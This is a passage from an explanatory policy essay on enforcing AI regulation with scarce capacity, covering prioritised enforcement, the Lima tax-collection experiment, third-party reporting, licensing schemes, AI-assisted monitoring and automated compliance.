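In the earlier example, complying costs each of 100 firms €3 million a year, and all of them violate because the regulator can fine only ten, chosen at random. Under prioritised enforcement, the regulator would instead write to ten named firms and promise to fine any that are still violating in two months. Each of the ten is then certain to be fined €20 million if it keeps violating, so it spends the €3 million to comply. Because the regulator hasn't had to fine any of them, it can still bring ten cases and can make the same promise to ten more firms.

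The regulator may not have to threaten all 100 firms. After four rounds, 60 violators are left, fewer than the tipping point of about 67, so complying would be cheaper for them even if the regulator went back to choosing at random. This only works if the first 40 firms keep complying, which the regulator can encourage by promising to fine them first if they violate again.

Some firms will ignore the letter or miss the deadline, and each one that does uses up a case. If 10% do, ten cases are enough to threaten all 100 firms. If 30% do, the ten cases run out after about 33 firms, of which about 23 have complied.

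The regulator also has to know which firms are violating the rules, or it can't send them letters. It has to finish cases quickly, because staff who spend six years on one firm can't carry out a threat against the next. Other firms have to see that it fined those that ignored the letter.

In *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) used game theory and simulations and found that concentrating sanctions in this way can tip a group into compliance with less punishment than random or "equal opportunity" enforcement needs, especially if warnings come first. Random enforcement against the 100 violators means ten fines a year indefinitely, whereas a threat that every firm believes leads to no fines.

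*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* explains the idea with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the authority can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. If the authority announces that it will punish Al first, Al complies. Bob is then the only person left to punish, so he complies too. Kleiman adds that a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect. If the regulator in the 100-firm example borrowed enough staff for one year to finish 16 cases, it could make complying cheaper than violating for every firm, then send the staff back.

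Suppose a regulator divides 100 firms into groups of ten and publishes the order in which it will take enforcement action against them. The last group would have to predict the choices of the nine groups ahead of it, and laboratory experiments suggest that people rarely think more than two or three steps ahead. The regulator can avoid this problem by threatening one group after another, so that each group can see what the previous one did.

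### The Lima experiment

In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) tested prioritised enforcement on 13,432 taxpayers in Jesús María, a relatively affluent district of Lima. All had missed the deadline for their property taxes or local service charges in the first quarter of 2021. Enforcement was limited because the district could garnish debtors' bank accounts, or take the money directly from them, only about 400 times a month.

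Half of the taxpayers, chosen at random, went through the usual procedure, in which the district notified debtors all at once, sent most of them a legal writ, and later garnished some accounts, mainly those of people who owed a lot. For the other half, Kapon and colleagues ranked people by how much they owed and how likely they were to pay. The district sent the top 400 a letter with a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would garnish their accounts. Whenever people paid, others moved up the list. The district promised the next 400 garnishment within 12 weeks, and told the rest only what they owed and that they might move up.

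| Collection actions, April to September 2021 | Prioritised | Usual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers notified of their debt | 1,573 | 4,314 |
| Taxpayers sent a writ | 1,306 | 3,620 |
| Garnishments | 533 | 531 |
| Share of unpaid early writs that led to garnishment | Over 97% | 31% |

The published version estimates, using a model of how taxpayers respond, that revenue increases by roughly 10% with collection actions held fixed. In the experiment itself, the district collected 9.2% more from the prioritised group over five months, or 7.5% after adjusting for a few very large payments, according to the February 2024 draft. The true effect may be larger, because prioritised enforcement took less work and employees used the time saved to help with the other group.

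Of the 805 people threatened over first-quarter debts, 371 missed their deadline, although the theory assumes that people who are certain to lose the money will pay at once. The district garnished 353 of them, on average 19 days late. The delay probably helped, since many people needed time to find the money. In a simulation with strict six-week deadlines and about the same number of garnishments, the gain in revenue fell to 1.8%.

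The 12-week letters had little effect, so people apparently didn't prepare for their turn. Those at the bottom of the list paid slightly less readily than people under the usual procedure, perhaps because they could tell from the letter that the district had no immediate plans for them. The writs worked about as well as the most urgent letters, even though the district followed up on fewer than a third of unpaid writs under the usual procedure. Kapon and colleagues suspect that taxpayers hadn't learned how weak these threats were, much as firms in Uruguay overestimated their chance of an audit.

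Jesús María eventually collected most of its taxes, so it was not in a low-compliance equilibrium. The experiment therefore shows that concentrated threats make better use of scarce enforcement capacity, but not that they can raise compliance with a rule that nearly everyone ignores. The district was also in a stronger position than most AI regulators, because it knew who owed money and how much, and could begin garnishment seven working days after serving a writ.

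### Lawsuits, bluffs and unequal treatment

A firm that receives one of the first ten letters pays €3 million while its competitors keep violating the same rule without being fined, so it may challenge the selection in court. Random enforcement also fines ten firms and leaves 90 alone, but nobody chooses the ten. A regulator can more easily defend the order in which it targets firms if it uses a public criterion, such as size, and moves quickly to the next group. However, with a public criterion, firms at the end of the list also know that they are safe for now, which may have reduced payments in Lima.

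Litigation is a bigger obstacle. If the ten firms appeal and the courts take five years to decide, the other 90 will see ten violators that have paid nothing. The regulator could start with violations that are easy to prove, such as a missing notice, but it might then spend its time on small firms and minor breaches while the most harmful conduct continues.

A regulator may also be tempted to threaten more firms than it can fine. Kapon and colleagues give the example of a city that threatens 50 people but can collect from only 20 at a time. If 60% pay, the city can carry out its threat against the remaining 20. If only half pay, 25 remain and the city can't collect from five of them, which gives anyone who hears about those five a reason to ignore the next threat. The risk is greatest for a new regulator, which can't know in advance how many firms will give in.

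### Reports from someone other than the violator

Under prioritised enforcement, firms comply only if they believe the regulator's threat. Reports from third parties can leave a false statement with no chance of succeeding, whatever anyone thinks of the regulator. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest.

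*Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, a working-paper version of the Danish study, puts evasion at 0.3% of the income reported by third parties such as employers, which was about 95% of all income, and at 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the study concluded that low evasion in rich countries owes more to third-party reporting than to honesty. Beliefs still mattered for income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and letters threatening an audit both raised self-reported income, and the 2010 version found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher audit probability, which the experiment in Uruguay did not find.

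AI regulation has no equivalent of the wage report yet, but several businesses hold information that could serve as one.

| Third party | What it could report | What it can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Which customers use enough computing power to train a large model | What the model can do and how the developer tested it |
| App store | Who supplies an app and what the app claims to do | Apps that run on ordinary websites |
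| Vendor of hiring software | Which employers use the software | How much weight an employer gives to its scores |
| Auditor | Which systems it examined and what it found | Systems that nobody asked it to examine |
| Business buyer | Whether the supplier provided the required documents | Whether the documents are accurate |

If vendors of hiring software had to send New York City a list of their customers, the city's consumer department could compare it with the published audits. An employer on the list without an audit might still be exempt, but the department would know whom to ask. It could write to those employers first, ten at a time if necessary. The vendors would only have to pass on information, whereas the intermediaries that helped states enforce their laws online mostly blocked or removed something.

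The reliability of a report depends on the incentives of whoever writes it. A Danish employer has little to gain from hiding an employee's wages, but an auditor may lose a client by reporting a problem. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that a separately rewarded supervisor can make monitoring more credible but may collude with the party it monitors. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models private regulators for AI companies, proposes rewarding regulators for vigilance. In practice, a public authority could assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work.

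Independent auditors could still be worth having even if customers relied on them too much. In the model from *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), more independent auditing leads AI vendors' customers to do less checking themselves, but the vendors still make more effort overall. Even honest audits miss defects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and recognises 80% of the defects in those. This auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular defect in one audit and a 69% chance over three.

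### Approval before sale

A firm that needs approval before selling a product, as American drug companies do, can't profit from a regulator's inaction. If 100 firms apply and the regulator can review ten a year, 90 have to wait. A staff shortage, which protects violators under ordinary enforcement, therefore hurts applicants. Long lawsuits hurt them too, because a company that spends five years in court over a refusal can't sell the product in the meantime.

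But honest firms also have to wait for approval, and customers go without useful products. The regulator will be under pressure to approve applications it hasn't read properly. New entrants may also find the wait harder to survive than established companies do, which gives established companies a reason to lobby for slow reviews.

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose licences that would lead non-compliant providers to stay out of the market by choice. Providers usually know their models better than the regulator does, so the scheme makes them bet money on those models. Each provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, and its permitted revenue depends on how its model performs in tests.

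Suppose the law requires a model to handle more than 90% of cases correctly. The entry fee is €9 million. The licence lets the provider earn €10 million if the model handles one randomly chosen test case correctly and nothing if it fails. A provider whose model is right 95% of the time expects to earn €9.5 million, so it pays the fee and enters, while one whose model is right 80% of the time expects only €8 million and stays out. These figures are invented, and a real test would use many cases to reduce the role of luck.

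Singh and colleagues prove that only certain kinds of rules allow such a scheme to attract every compliant provider and exclude all others. The main condition is that a provider must not be able to comply by mixing two models that each violate the rule. For example, a rule might require hiring software to recommend between 40% and 60% of applicants. A model that recommends 30% and one that recommends 70% both violate the rule, but a provider that uses each for half of the applicants complies, because it recommends 50% on average. The provider's expected revenue is the average of what the two models would earn separately, so terms that make both models unprofitable also make the compliant mixture unprofitable.

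Under this scheme, widespread violation can't protect a provider, because its choice depends on the regulator's power to limit revenue and stop unlicensed sales rather than on how many others violate. Proving that a company has no licence is much easier than proving that its model is unsafe, but somebody still has to find the company and act. Singh and colleagues have tested the idea on datasets but not in a real market.

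### Monitoring with AI

Regulators could use AI to check thousands of websites or documents at little cost. This would help most where violations are visible but too numerous for staff to find. It could also give regulators more work without improving compliance.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its harmful conduct, which the regulator then has to detect from scratch. Depending on the costs and sanctions, the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning. Better monitoring can stop the redesigning, but only if the regulator invests more than a threshold amount. Below that threshold, the regulator may do more work and detect more violations while total harm stays the same. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign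 cheaper.

This result is theoretical, but a field trial in Chile found that violators do adapt. *Slippery Fish* (2021) describes randomised audits of vendors selling fish illegally, with mystery shoppers tracking their sales. Audits were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule and, surprisingly, when they were very frequent, because the vendors learned to exploit loopholes. A campaign to inform consumers was almost as cost-effective as the audits.

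Regulators can try to write rules that are harder to evade. In the simulation from *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), ordinary rule updates reduced an index of consumer harm by 0.008 (from 0.202 to 0.194), while rules designed to prevent gaming reduced it by 0.025. Georgetown Law (2026) recommends giving agencies explicit power to order the redesign of harmful products and requiring companies to document how they turn policy into code. With such records, an agency might not have to start over whenever a company changes its software.

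Human review can become the next bottleneck, and Jin and colleagues find that false alarms then matter as much as the detection rate. If 500 of 10,000 chatbots fail to identify themselves as machines and officials have time to review only 200 suspected cases, each false alarm takes up a review that could have gone to a real violation.

| Share of violations the software detects | Share of compliant chatbots it wrongly flags | Total flagged | Violations confirmed in 200 reviews |
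|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 925 | 97 |
| 100% | 5% | 975 | 103 |
| 90% | 1% | 545 | 165 |

In this invented example, perfect detection adds only six confirmed violations, whereas reducing false alarms adds 68. Even then, the regulator may lack the staff to impose 165 fines, in which case it would have to decide which firms to pursue first.

A regulator can also trust its software too much. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) study an authority whose checks both deter violations and supply the data for its predictions. An earlier version of the paper, *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), points out that if the authority stops checking firms that look safe, it won't notice when they change. New York's consumer department made a similar mistake without any software when it was reassured by a lack of complaints about hiring tools. Some random checks of apparently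 safe firms are therefore worthwhile, even if most find nothing.

### Cheaper compliance

AI may also reduce what firms spend on compliance. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to do much of the work that regulation requires, such as testing models, writing transparency reports, reporting incidents and following changes in the law. They are more cautious than the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects compliance costs to fall almost to zero. AI agents can't do some compliance tasks, such as guarding a data centre. A Lawfare article on the same idea adds that automation may not remove opportunity costs, such as the profit a company forgoes when a rule makes it use its resources differently.

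Lower compliance costs could remove the low-compliance equilibrium without any change at the regulator. When all 100 firms in the example violate, each expects to lose €2 million in fines. If compliance cost €1.9 million instead of €3 million, each firm would do better to comply even if all the others violated. The New York employer in the earlier example would need a much larger reduction, of more than 85%, because its audit costs $20,000 and its expected penalty is $3,000. Even a cheap audit could still expose the employer to a discrimination lawsuit.

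The same technology could make evasion easier. A company could use AI to produce convincing documents about tests it never ran, or to redesign a product after each sanction, as in the model by Jin and colleagues. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that proper use of compliance software could serve as evidence that a firm complied. That would save regulators work only if they could check what the software had done.

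O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can perform the necessary tasks cheaply enough. Such a trigger would give firms less reason to complain that a rule is premature. But somebody would have to decide when the tools were good enough, and firms that wanted a delay could dispute that decision. EU lawmakers rejected a comparable trigger, tied to the availability of standards, for the high-risk duties.

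### Rules for few firms and rules for many

The best remedy depends on how many firms a rule covers and why the regulator can't enforce it. The AI Office can write to every major developer of general-purpose models, as it did in its first weeks with enforcement powers, so dealing with them ten at a time would add little. It has more trouble proving violations and acting quickly. Its own model evaluations and reports from cloud providers would help more, as would approval before release if legislators were willing to require it. Reviewing 30 developers is feasible, unlike reviewing every employer that uses hiring software.

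With so few firms, a regulator can also reward good conduct. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) points out that regulators reward firms with strong compliance records as well as punishing violators, and that the largest possible fine may then not be the best one. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission has said it will focus on whether developers that signed its code of practice follow it, and that signatories can count on "increased trust". That trust benefits a developer only if the AI Office examines non-signatories more closely.

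| Rule | Firms covered | Main obstacle | Most suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | A few dozen | Proof and delay | Model evaluations, cloud reports, possibly licences | Long lawsuits, or approvals without proper review |
| Labels on chatbots | Thousands | Too many visible violations | Automated checks, then threats to small groups | False alarms and threats that the regulator can't keep |
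| Audits of hiring software | Unknown | Nobody knows whom the rule covers | Customer lists from vendors, then threats to small groups | Captured auditors and disputes over scope |
| Signs about emotion-reading cameras | Unknown | Customers can't see the violation | Reports from camera suppliers and random inspections | Suppliers outside the regulator's reach |

The order of the steps matters for the rules that cover many firms. If New York City threatened ten employers before it had the vendors' lists, it would probably choose ones that had already published an audit, because those are the only ones it can easily find. Employers that had published nothing would learn that it was safer not to publish.
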